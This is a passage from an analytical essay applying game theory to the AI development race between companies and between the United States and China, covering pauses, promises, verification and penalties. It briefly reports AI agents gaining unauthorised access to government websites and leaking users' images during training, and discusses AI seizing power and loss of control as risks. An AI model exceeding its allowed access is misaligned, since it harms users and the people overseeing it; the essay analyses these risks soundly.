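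A company that pauses while its rivals race must, at least for the moment, prefer S to P. In the two-prize model, a private penalty for racing can explain this preference, but the shared danger can't, because a lone pause doesn't remove it. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first table, a seven-point penalty was enough to produce an assurance game. Above 16 points, the game becomes Harmony, and the company stops even if nobody else does.

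OpenAI had plenty of private costs to consider. Its agents had gained unauthorised access to government websites, and one had reached a public chatbot service during a training task and leaked users' images. Incidents like these can lead to lawsuits and investigations. In September OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company with that kind of shortage may give up less by pausing, since it can use the training chips to serve customers.

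Anthropic's delay looks more like a free choice, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. But the delay also served the company's interests. Anthropic used the time partly to protect its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Stolen weights could be dangerous in the wrong hands, and they would also give a competitor Anthropic's product for free. A reputation for caution also helps with hiring. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Such a reward for restraint changes the game in the same way as a disadvantage of racing.

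The company also listed its shares on 19 November. They rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy them that day, so Tech Trenches does not estimate how much of the rise was due to Amodei's essay. The post gives more weight to the prospectus, because a false statement there carries legal risk. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could cost it revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors.

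The pauses were also short, and P − S is small if a rival can't gain much ground during a pause. A developer might accept a six-week delay but refuse a year-long one. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but outsiders can't easily distinguish a delay of that length from an ordinary schedule slip. The Mythos episode lasted longer, and he says Anthropic probably lost a large part of a several-month lead because of it. If so, it is the best example here of a developer losing ground because of its caution. But theory predicts such caution from a leader, which has room to wait, so the episode may be weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it were level or behind.

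### How much a lead is worth

Whether any of these companies would exploit a rival's longer pause depends on the first-mover gain, m = (0.5 − x)(A − B). Amodei estimates that American developers are a few months apart, and a race that close would affect m in two opposite ways. If the follower soon catches up, coming second is worth nearly as much as coming first, so A − B is small, which reduces m. But even a brief delay can make a company lose first place. That lowers x, its chance of winning while it holds back and the other races, which raises m.

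If AI speeds up its own development, a lead could grow instead of closing, because the developer with the best model might use it to build a better one sooner. The Straits Times reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The table applies these possibilities to the running example, with A = 100 and c = 25. The values of B and x are illustrations, not estimates.

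| Situation | B | x | First-mover gain (m) | Required confidence (q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 20 | 0.3 | 16 | 64% |
| Followers catch up quickly | 60 | 0.3 | 8 | 32% |
| Followers catch up quickly, but a short delay often costs first place | 60 | 0.1 | 16 | 64% |
| A lead grows by itself | 0 | 0.1 | 40 | none is enough |

If leads compound, the race could become a prisoner's dilemma. But Amodei fears that the same process could outrun people's ability to control AI, so c would rise too. With c at 50, the last row would again be an assurance game, with a required confidence of 80%. METR's figure shows that the process has begun, but not whether it raises the prize faster than the danger.

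Security work has a similar double effect. By protecting its weights, Anthropic lowers the risk that somebody dangerous will steal them, but it also makes it harder for followers to catch up. The measures Amodei supports against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one, have the same two effects. Both kinds of protection reduce c and increase A − B.

The number of serious competitors matters too. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. If so, each has to trust only one rival. Google would dispute their dominance, since it says its latest Gemini 4 model ranks first on an index of coding ability.

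A company can also build a lead that nobody sees. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities outpace that research. When new capabilities stay hidden until a firm deploys them, a longer delay before deployment makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can get further ahead before its rival responds. This is a problem for the kind of restraint Musk thought most likely. He said research itself would probably not slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. The industry would then look cautious from outside while the gap between its public and private models widened.

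### Readings that don't fit an assurance game

Aumann's objection to promises applies to the chief executives' essays, since a company that planned to race could have published the same essays. Critics also suspect a commercial motive. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings by Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, similarly says that rules for companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules.

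These critics may well be right about the motive, but that wouldn't show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If joint restraint kept out newcomers and let the leaders earn more from the models they already had, R would rise. Those profits could put the leaders in an assurance game even if they didn't care about the danger. The public would have good reason to distrust an agreement made for profit, but that motive would be a poor reason to expect its members to break it. However, newcomers outside the agreement would have more to gain by racing.

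The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen rejects the premise that everyone would be better off with a slowdown. He has argued that faster development is good for people in general, and on that view the race is a Deadlock. Fudenberg and Koh list him among those who argue that a rival will press ahead if one side slows down. That separate claim compares P with S, while a Deadlock depends on how P compares with R.

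Their model can be used to estimate how dangerous racing would have to be for him to be wrong about the firms' own interests. Suppose that profits would grow by 20% a year if both firms raced at full speed, and by 10% if both kept pace with safety research. The firms would then prefer to keep pace only if racing carried a risk of disaster equivalent to more than about 10% a year. If both growth rates tripled, that threshold would triple too. Faster growth in AI profits therefore makes Deadlock more likely unless the danger also grows. The calculation counts only the profits that a disaster would destroy, so a firm that also cared about the harm to everyone else would prefer restraint at a lower risk.

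Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and restraint is the only equilibrium when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, as in an assurance game. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but even very fast progress doesn't rule out the equilibrium in which both firms race.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested in September 2026 that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He could have meant that each company will take enough care on its own, which would make the game Harmony, or that there is too little danger to justify a slowdown, which would make it Deadlock. The difference matters to Anthropic because its promise to match careful rivals depends on strong evidence about all of them. If Meta had a highly capable model and saw no need for burdensome precautions, the promise would no longer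 bind Anthropic, however careful OpenAI and Google were.

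## Evidence from the United States and China

Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. American officials make a similar argument about China. Whether the race they describe is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what each government would do if it were sure the other was holding back, and neither government has said what it would do in that case.

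### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument for an American race in 2024. He predicted that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, that China could still catch up, and that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find four premises behind arguments of this kind:

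- AGI is feasible soon.
- A country that controls AGI while its rivals do not can dominate them.
- Every country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that power.
- Some other country is already racing, or is likely to.

They represent this view with payoffs of T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, which make a prisoner's dilemma. But the premises support only P > S, meaning that the United States does better to race if China races. To get a prisoner's dilemma, an advocate must also argue that the United States would do better to race even if China held back. Someone who wants dominance for its own sake might believe that, but a country that races only to survive has less reason to, because racing is itself dangerous.

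The claim that those dangers are manageable is therefore the weakest part of the argument. Aschenbrenner argued that a "healthy lead" would let the United States slow down near the end and spend the time on safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that he seemed to assume China would not attack before the United States finished. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its safety rules, or overthrow the Chinese government without causing unacceptable harm. It would also have to care about safety once it was ahead, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the current administration does. The plan also gives China more reason to race, because losing would mean accepting American terms.

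Current American statements mix fear with greed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued from fear when he said in November that "We must stay ahead" because American laboratories at the frontier are the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). President Donald Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. He was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

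Taken literally, Trump's objection means that he would reject strict limits whatever China did, even if it fully complied with them, as in a prisoner's dilemma or a Deadlock. But he also said that he and China's leader, Xi Jinping, both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety. He may prefer mild joint restraint to a race, but prefer a race to strict joint restraint.

### The case for an assurance game

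Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma above and change its payoffs in three steps.

| Claim | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | prisoner's dilemma |
| Racing is more dangerous than its advocates think | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | prisoner's dilemma |
| The winner may be unable to dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | on the border |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the dangers | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | assurance game |

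They warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the 33% confidence requirement implied by the last row is not an estimate.

For the first step, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five dangers. Three are close to Katzke and Futerman's: AI systems seizing power, people using AGI to seize it, and preventive war. They add that a series of smaller disruptions might end in collapse, and that competition might push institutions to gradually hand control to AI. Advocates of racing often reply that researchers need frontier models to study alignment, which means making AI systems act as their makers intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that alignment alone would remove only the danger of AI systems seizing power. Racing also leaves less time for alignment research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces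 it.

The second step assumes that a small lead may not be worth much. A country may need AI many generations ahead of its rival's to dominate it, and the rival can prevent such a lead by stealing models. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, observers generally put AI companies at levels two to three, while stopping the most capable states requires level five. A country that fears defeat could also sabotage its rival's data centres.

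These two steps are in some tension. A preventive war and the use of AGI to dominate others are both more likely if AGI brings a decisive advantage. If it doesn't, racing is less rewarding but also less dangerous, although a mistaken belief in the advantage could still start a war. The danger from misaligned AI does not depend on either country gaining dominance.

The third step is the weakest, because it raises the payoff from mutual restraint by assuming that the two countries can cooperate effectively. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not try to estimate how likely that is. But they may not need this step. Their first step lowers only P, although a country racing alone would create some of the same dangers. If T and S also fell by a point, the second step would lower T to 2, below the 3 points from mutual restraint. The race would then be an assurance game even without any extra benefit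 from cooperation, though the required confidence would be 67%.

They take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to. They think no rival is certain to race, and that one country's restraint makes the other substantially less likely to. That premise is optimistic, since the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after the United States gave up its own.

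*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, warns the United States that it could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of the AI. War becomes more likely because AI leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles.

The risk of losing to China is large mainly if China races too, so it lowers the payoff when both race (P) much more than the payoff from racing alone (T). War and loss of control also threaten a country that races alone, so they could bring T below the payoff when both hold back (R). Rendall and colleagues do not show that these two risks are large enough to bring T below R. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but such an AI might fail to gain power.

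The case for a game with less conflict is stronger for safety research. No state gains if its rival loses control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share safety methods whatever the other does. The game is then Harmony, in which cooperating is always the best choice, unless the rival would use safer methods mainly to go faster. As a precedent, the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

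### What the two governments have said and done

Both governments say that people should remain in control of AI. China's Global AI Governance Initiative called for this in 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Neither proposal committed China to limiting how capable its models become.

In September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost the same except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*,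 2026).

The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Early that month Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). In the same speech he said the countries would keep competing (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

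Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously and that people should always be involved in military decisions. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the American government broadcaster VOA, notes that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement. It does not mention a formal session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether one took place.

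An incident channel requires little sacrifice, and each country benefits from a warning even if the other is racing. Agreeing to one therefore reveals little about whether either country would accept restraint that requires a larger sacrifice. The channel could still help by preventing the false alarms that can end restraint in repeated play.

Keeping military AI under human control is more of a sacrifice, because a force that waits for human approval may lose time to one that doesn't. Bessent said that human control had "nothing to do with competition", but Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military has tried to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. The United States also plans to expand its military's AI and drone capabilities through a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which its Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced in September.

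The United States has both loosened and tightened its export controls. It allows China to buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, under licence. Rendall and colleagues took this loosening as a sign that the United States was not consistently racing. On 16 November, after their paper appeared, the Commerce Department tightened its rules, including those on foreign data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

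Bessent added that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind. A country sprinting towards AGI would presumably buy every good chip it could get. The low orders suggest that China either is not sprinting or expects a long race and does not want to depend on a supplier that could cut it off.

### Are they running the same race?

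Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States may be more focused on developing frontier models and China on spreading AI through its economy. They cite only two articles, one of which presents the views of Rishi Sunak, a former British prime minister. But China's official plans fit the description. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for how widely people use AI rather than for model capabilities.

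This difference could put the two countries in different games. Suppose the shared catastrophe cost c is 10, and the United States values coming first at 100 and second at 20, as in the running example. Its first-mover gain m is 16, so it does better by racing, whatever China does. China also values first place at 100 but second place at 60, because it can put somebody else's invention to wide use. Its first-mover gain is only 8, so it would hold back if it were at least 80% confident that the United States would too. But if China understands the American payoffs, it will expect the United States to race, so it races as well.

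Export controls could remove this difference, because a country needs chips to use AI widely as well as to develop it. If the controls lowered China's payoff from coming second from 60 to 20, its first-mover gain would rise to 16 and it too would be in a prisoner's dilemma. But the controls also make it harder for China to come first, which reduces its gain from racing. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

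Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, doubts that China is racing. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He finds no support for it in China's public rhetoric or in public evidence on its investment and concentration of resources. Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and compare it to past cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competition exaggerated a foreign threat.

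In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argued that no race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers were releasing many frontier models for anyone to download. They thought all of this would be quite unlikely in a real race.

Some evidence suggests that China may be racing. In September 2025 the chief executive of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, named superintelligence as its goal, and Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from the following month that China was starting to talk about the subject. But Alibaba's goal doesn't show that the Chinese government has a programme to build superintelligence. A government could also hide such a programme, as the Soviet Union hid its work on biological weapons, so China's moderate public rhetoric is weak evidence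 that it isn't racing. The apparent lack of concentrated resources is somewhat better evidence, since very large data centres are hard to conceal.

The dispute is partly about what counts as racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country races if its main aim in AI development is to reach AGI before others, which gives it reasons to avoid slowing down and to slow its competitors. American policy in November 2026 comes close to this definition, since officials promised to stay ahead and tightened the limits on chips for China. The United States may therefore be racing while China is not yet doing so.

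### What each side wants and what it believes

This evidence does not establish whether either country would exploit the other's restraint. American officials have said that they want to lead, and Chinese officials have said that they want cooperation and human control, but these aims are compatible with both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. There is better evidence of what the American government believes, because its officials describe China as the only serious competitor and Chinese models as a threat. The Chinese government's beliefs are harder to establish from its public statements, but American promises to stay ahead give it reason to expect that the United States would exploit any chance to get ahead.

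Mistaken beliefs can produce the same behaviour as a real prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both countries have the payoffs of the running assurance game, with c = 25, so each needs to be 64% confident that the other will hold back before doing so itself. Each thinks a rival with those payoffs would certainly hold back, but sees a 40% chance that the rival has prisoner's dilemma payoffs and would race regardless. That leaves each only 60% confident in the other, so both race. Each may then take the other's racing as proof of its suspicion.

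Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that an American race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy by convincing China that it has to race too. Their warning matters most if China is not yet racing, and much less if China already has a secret programme that it means to continue whatever the United States does.

A government could clarify its preferences by saying what it would do if the other side proved it had stopped. Anthropic has published conditional promises of this kind about its competitors, but neither the US nor the Chinese government has made one about the other.

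## Changing what rivals believe about each other

In the running example of an assurance game (c = 25), two developers will race if each is 60% confident that the other will hold back, because holding back requires at least 64% confidence. If each had reason to trust the other slightly more, both would hold back, even with the same payoffs.

Greater trust would not help in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. With c = 10, a developer that is certain its rival will show restraint still gains 6 points by racing.

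### Promises

The easiest way to try to gain a rival's trust is to promise restraint. Aumann objected that the rival would learn nothing from the promise, because a developer that meant to race would make the same one, hoping to get 51 points instead of 35.

The economist Joseph Farrell found the objection compelling only if the speaker decides what to do before speaking. A developer that hasn't decided yet, and expects its rival to believe what it says, does best to promise restraint and keep the promise, since that brings 60 points instead of 51.

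*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested both arguments with 252 people in Barcelona, mostly students. They played in changing pairs, and in most sessions one player sent the other a written note saying which choice to expect. In the assurance games, cooperating was the better choice only if a player was confident enough that the other would cooperate, and the confidence needed ranged from 67% to 87.5%.

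| Game | Message | Both players cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | none | 16% |
| Assurance game | sent before the sender chose | 86% |
| Assurance game | sent after the sender chose | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | sent before the sender chose | 2% |

In the assurance game, promises worked very well when senders made them before choosing. When senders had already chosen, some groups almost always cooperated and others almost never did. In the prisoner's dilemma, 79% of messages promised cooperation, but players cooperated only 10% of the time.

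Another experiment found a much weaker effect. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) had students in Manchester send each other messages by computer, announcing their intentions at the same time. Messages raised mutual cooperation only from 5.5% to 18.5% in a game where Aumann's objection applies. They raised it from 2% to 70% in a similar game where a defector doesn't care what the other player does, so nobody gains from a false promise.

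This seems to support Aumann, but when Charness repeated the first Manchester game with one-way written notes, both players cooperated 84% of the time. He could not tell whether the difference came from the kind of message, the number of senders or the students.

AI developers may be closer to the less favourable versions of these experiments. They order chips and plan training runs long in advance, so a company may already have decided what to do before it announces restraint. The students were also strangers with no history of rivalry.

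### Concessions that an exploiter would not copy

A promise would be more convincing if it came with a sacrifice that only an honest developer would make. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) shows that such signals can work if trustworthy parties will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

Suppose each developer thinks its rival has a 60% chance of being a cooperator, with the assurance-game payoffs (c = 25), and a 40% chance of being an exploiter, with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs (c = 10). Before choosing whether to race, both decide at the same time whether to make a concession that lowers their own payoff by 12 points. Cooperators refrain from racing only if both sides have made the concession.

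- A cooperator that makes the concession has a 60% chance of mutual restraint, worth 60, instead of mutual racing, worth 35. That chance is worth 0.6 × 25 = 15 points, so the concession is worthwhile.
- An exploiter that makes it has a 60% chance of racing against a restrained rival, worth 66, instead of mutual racing, worth 50. That chance is worth only 0.6 × 16 = 9.6 points, so the exploiter doesn't bother.

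A developer that sees its rival make the concession can therefore be sure that the rival is a cooperator. Two cooperators end up with 48 points each, net of their concessions, compared with 35 if they had raced.

Giving up anywhere between 9.6 and 15 points would work. Exploiters would copy a smaller concession, and even cooperators would refuse to make a larger one. If each thought the other only 20% likely to be a cooperator, the range would fall to between 3.2 and 5 points. Rivals that distrust each other should therefore start with smaller concessions.

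In Kydd's own model, the concession is a first round of the same game with different stakes, so how much a state loses by making it depends on what the other side does. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains that the model implies some size of first round will separate cooperators from exploiters, however little trust there is. Offensive realists doubt that states can find such signals, arguing that frightened states won't risk a large concession and that hostile ones will readily copy a small one.

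Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all undergraduates. They told each player the chance that the other was a cooperator, and varied the first-round stakes from a fifth of the second-round stakes to twice as much. With the smallest stakes, cooperators made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves, so such a move revealed little about the player. With the largest stakes, cooperators made nearly 85% of them, but many cooperators wouldn't risk cooperating in the first round. Pairs of cooperators did best with stakes in between, as Kydd predicted.

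But they cooperated far less often than the model implied. In 14 of the 18 versions of the game, the model predicted that two cooperators would always cooperate in the second round, but they fell well short of that. Low initial trust also made cooperation substantially rarer, although in theory the right stakes should have overcome the distrust. Governments that distrust each other, such as those of the United States and China, may therefore find reassurance harder than the theory suggests.

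A concession must also be as big a sacrifice as it appears to be. If a company pauses when it needs the time for security work anyway, an exploiter in the same position would pause too, so rivals should learn little from the pause.

A leading state might also have to reassure others about what it would do after winning. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could commit itself not to abuse a decisive advantage from AI. It concludes that this would be hard if adversaries were confident that the United States would gain such an advantage and want to use it against them, but more feasible if they were unsure. Such a commitment would make holding back alone less dangerous. Earlier, making defeat 20 points worse raised the required confidence q* from 64% to 69%. A rival that no longer feared this extra loss would again need only 64%.

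### Conditional promises

A developer can also promise to restrain itself on the condition that its rival does the same. Suppose A and B each decide whether to sign an agreement that takes effect only if both sign. If B signs, A gets 60 by signing too and 35 by refusing, since without A's signature both race. If B refuses, A gets 35 either way. As long as signatories keep their word, A loses nothing by signing, however unlikely it thinks B is to sign.

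A minimum-participation clause does the same for a larger group, because the agreement starts only when a set number have joined. In the earlier example of eleven developers with assurance-game payoffs, a minimum of five would be too low, because each member would still gain by leaving. A minimum of eight, the critical mass, would hold without enforcement. If a single racer can expose everyone to the full danger, the clause has to require all the developers to join, which gives each of them a veto.

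These clauses protect a developer from rivals that don't sign, but not from rivals that sign and cheat. An exploiter would sign, since it gets 66 by racing against a rival that keeps the agreement and only 50 if there is no agreement. If A thought there was a 40% chance that B was an exploiter, B's signature shouldn't change that estimate, and A would still be 4 percentage points short of the confidence it needs. Conditional promises are most useful when both sides want restraint and each is unsure only whether the other expects it. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both sides would sign and then cheat.

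Rewarding a rival's restraint with one's own has a similar drawback. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* describes a model in which a state that reliably returns cooperation gives hostile states a strong reason to cooperate for the time being, which makes their cooperation weaker evidence of their intentions. A government might reasonably accept this, since it still benefits from a hostile state's temporary restraint, but it should not treat a good record on small matters as proof of how its rival will behave when more is at stake.

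### What inspectors could see

Inspection can address the remaining doubt by showing what a rival is doing, regardless of what the rival wants, and it doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose an inspection never flags a rival that is holding back, but detects only some of those that are racing. The table shows what share of racing rivals it must detect for a clean report to make a developer 64% confident that a rival is holding back.

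| Confidence before the inspection | Share of racers it must catch |
|---|---|
| 60% | 16% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 30% | 76% |
| 10% | 94% |

A weak inspection is therefore enough for rivals that almost trust each other, while deeply suspicious ones need a very good one.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assessed how well states could check several kinds of AI agreement.

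| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | verifiable | verifiable |
| Regulate computations in data centres | not verifiable | verifiable |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | not verifiable | perhaps verifiable |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | very limited | limited |

The second row matters most for a race, because developers train and run their largest models in data centres. Satellites and spies can show roughly how much a country is investing in chips and electricity, but they can't reliably show what the chips are computing. From outside, a large training run might look much the same as a chatbot serving many users. Models that a company uses only internally are especially hard to detect, since there is no public release.

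Harack and colleagues propose that countries install special-purpose verification hardware in one another's data centres and examine the results in a new data centre that both sides have checked. They focus on chips because physical objects are easier to control than data or algorithms. They also assume developers will be able to spread a training run over many small data centres, so inspecting only the largest sites would not be enough.

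In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) note that many of the ideal technical tools are not yet feasible, but that physical inspections of data centres can often replace them. Governments could start inspections sooner, if they were willing to let a rival's inspectors in.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Verification has historically worked under those conditions. But today's leading developers sell access to general-purpose models and can use the same chips to train models and serve customers, so their most dangerous project might look much like their ordinary business.

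The new hardware cannot monitor a data centre that nobody has declared. Algorithmic advances would also be hard to detect, because a researcher can think of a better algorithm without using many chips. If such algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power, a limit on computing would have to tighten over time.

The five-year estimate is a judgement about work that has hardly begun. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, notes that researchers had not yet examined many implementation questions in detail. Countries that expect AGI before 2030 may have to rely on cruder inspections.

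Harack and colleagues compare the lack of verification to a prisoner's dilemma, in which players often can't achieve mutual cooperation. But in a prisoner's dilemma, verification helps only if a detected violation has consequences, such as a penalty or, in repeated play, a rival's decision to start racing too. To respond by racing, the rival must also learn of the violation in time.

### Knowing what a rival can do

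Inspection might also make a race worse, because Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that public knowledge of capabilities is dangerous when a small lead makes victory very likely.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, when an uncontrolled superintelligence is twice as bad as a safe win is good (C = 2), two states that believe they are equally capable are in an assurance game. If an inspection then reveals a capability gap of 0.1, both will race, ending an agreement that they might otherwise have kept.

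But this is an argument against revealing how capable a rival's AI is. To choose restraint in an assurance game, a developer needs to know whether its rival is complying with the agreement. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, describes ideal verification as showing that an actor is following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets.

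*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes how this could work. While a developer trains a model, its hardware produces cryptographic commitments, which act like a fingerprint of the data and computations without revealing them. Later, the developer supplies the original data in a secure data centre that both sides oversee. The fingerprint shows whether the data is genuine, and a jointly agreed program checks it against the rules. The other side sees only the result, such as whether any training run exceeded the limit. The tests can also stay partly secret so that the developer can't prepare for them.

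OpenMined, a non-profit, has already demonstrated a simpler version with Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute. It lets several parties inspect a program together and then run it on one another's private data without seeing that data. The method relies on security features in recent AI chips. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not count on it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. Rival companies could therefore use it sooner than rival governments.

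The two kinds of transparency are easier to separate under some rules than others. If a rule requires companies to wait 60 days before using a new model, an inspector can confirm that a company waited without learning how good the model is. A ban on models above a certain level of capability reveals more, since rivals learn from a clean report that the company is below that level.

Some forms of restraint also require developers to know who is ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium with restraint, a firm that is behind develops at full speed, while a leader that has gone far enough beyond what safety research can handle waits for that research or its rival to catch up. Each firm can follow this plan only if it can see the other's progress. Hidden capabilities therefore make restraint harder to sustain in their model. But if inspectors could detect cheating, the rival could respond without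 knowing exactly how capable the hidden system was.

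## Changing the payoffs and the perceived danger

Promises and inspections can raise a developer's confidence that its rival will hold back. The alternative is to lower the confidence the developer needs before it holds back too. In the two-prize model, this threshold is q* = m/c, where m is the first-mover gain and c is the loss from a shared catastrophe. In the running example, it is 16/25, or 64%. Shrinking m or raising c makes restraint easier.

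So does a penalty f that only racers pay. It lowers T and P by f, so R − T becomes c − m + f, P − S becomes m − f, and

q* = (m − f)/c.

Four very different changes would each halve the required confidence. Abraham and colleagues do not make this comparison, but the figures follow from their payoffs.

| Change | Required confidence (q*) | Payoff if both still race (P) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 35 |
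| The winner gives the loser 20 points, which halves the gap between the prizes | 32% | 35 |
| A restrained developer's chance of beating a racer rises from 30% to 40%, which halves the speed advantage | 32% | 35 |
| Each racer pays a penalty of 8 | 32% | 27 |
| The shared catastrophe cost doubles to 50 | 32% | 10 |

Each change would also turn the prisoner's dilemma with c = 10 into an assurance game, with a required confidence of 80%. The last column shows what each developer gets if both race anyway. Making AI more dangerous would be a bad way to encourage restraint, because two racers would then get 10 points each instead of 35. Persuading developers of a danger that already exists would not lower their payoffs in this way.

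A penalty above 16 also removes the racing equilibrium, which makes the game Harmony.

### Sharing the prize and limiting computing power

The 20-point gift in the table is a simple form of benefit sharing. But the winner has to share after it has won, when it may be too powerful for anyone to force it to. The fur seal treaty of 1911 also divided the catch, but no country could use one good season to escape the treaty permanently. Rival companies could make a promise to share harder to break by exchanging stock before anyone wins.

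Sharing works better if only a developer that held back can collect. The same 20 points would then lower q* to 8%, because a developer that raced would lose its claim to compensation. But somebody would have to establish who had raced.

An agreed limit on computing power would reduce the speed advantage, since a racer could still skip safety work but could not also buy a larger training run. It might also reduce the danger. If m and c both halved, q* would stay at 64%, so restraint would be no easier to agree on. The limit would still be worth having, because two racers would get 47.5 points each instead of 35.

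### Penalties from a government

Liability law makes developers pay for the harm they cause. It deters small harms better than catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If racing carries a 5% chance of disaster, an expected penalty of 8 points requires damages of 160 points, more than the 100-point first prize. A company that could lose only that prize would face an expected penalty of 5 points, and q* would be 44%.

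Under licensing, a regulator can punish a company for skipping precautions without waiting for a disaster. If inspectors caught 80% of offenders, a fine of 10 points would create the same expected penalty of 8. But the regulator must know which precautions matter, and no regulator has authority over both the United States and China.

One government can still restrain its own developers. Suppose it imposes a penalty above 16, so that they hold back whatever happens abroad. If c is 25, a foreign rival that sees this gets 60 points by holding back too and 51 by racing, so the race ends. If c is 10, the rival gets 66 by racing, so it keeps racing and the law has given it a lead.

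### When a penalty is worth imposing

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presented an early model of AI regulation and warned that regulation could do harm where no dilemma existed. In the model, developers can work safely or skip precautions and go faster. An unsafe developer risks a setback that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy is doing well.

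Suppose the prize is large and close, and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. The model then has three zones, depending on the probability of a setback:

- Below 33%, developers choose unsafe work and are collectively better off for it. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone, and regulation there would sacrifice useful progress.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off if everyone worked safely, but most end up working unsafely. This is the dilemma zone, where regulation helps.
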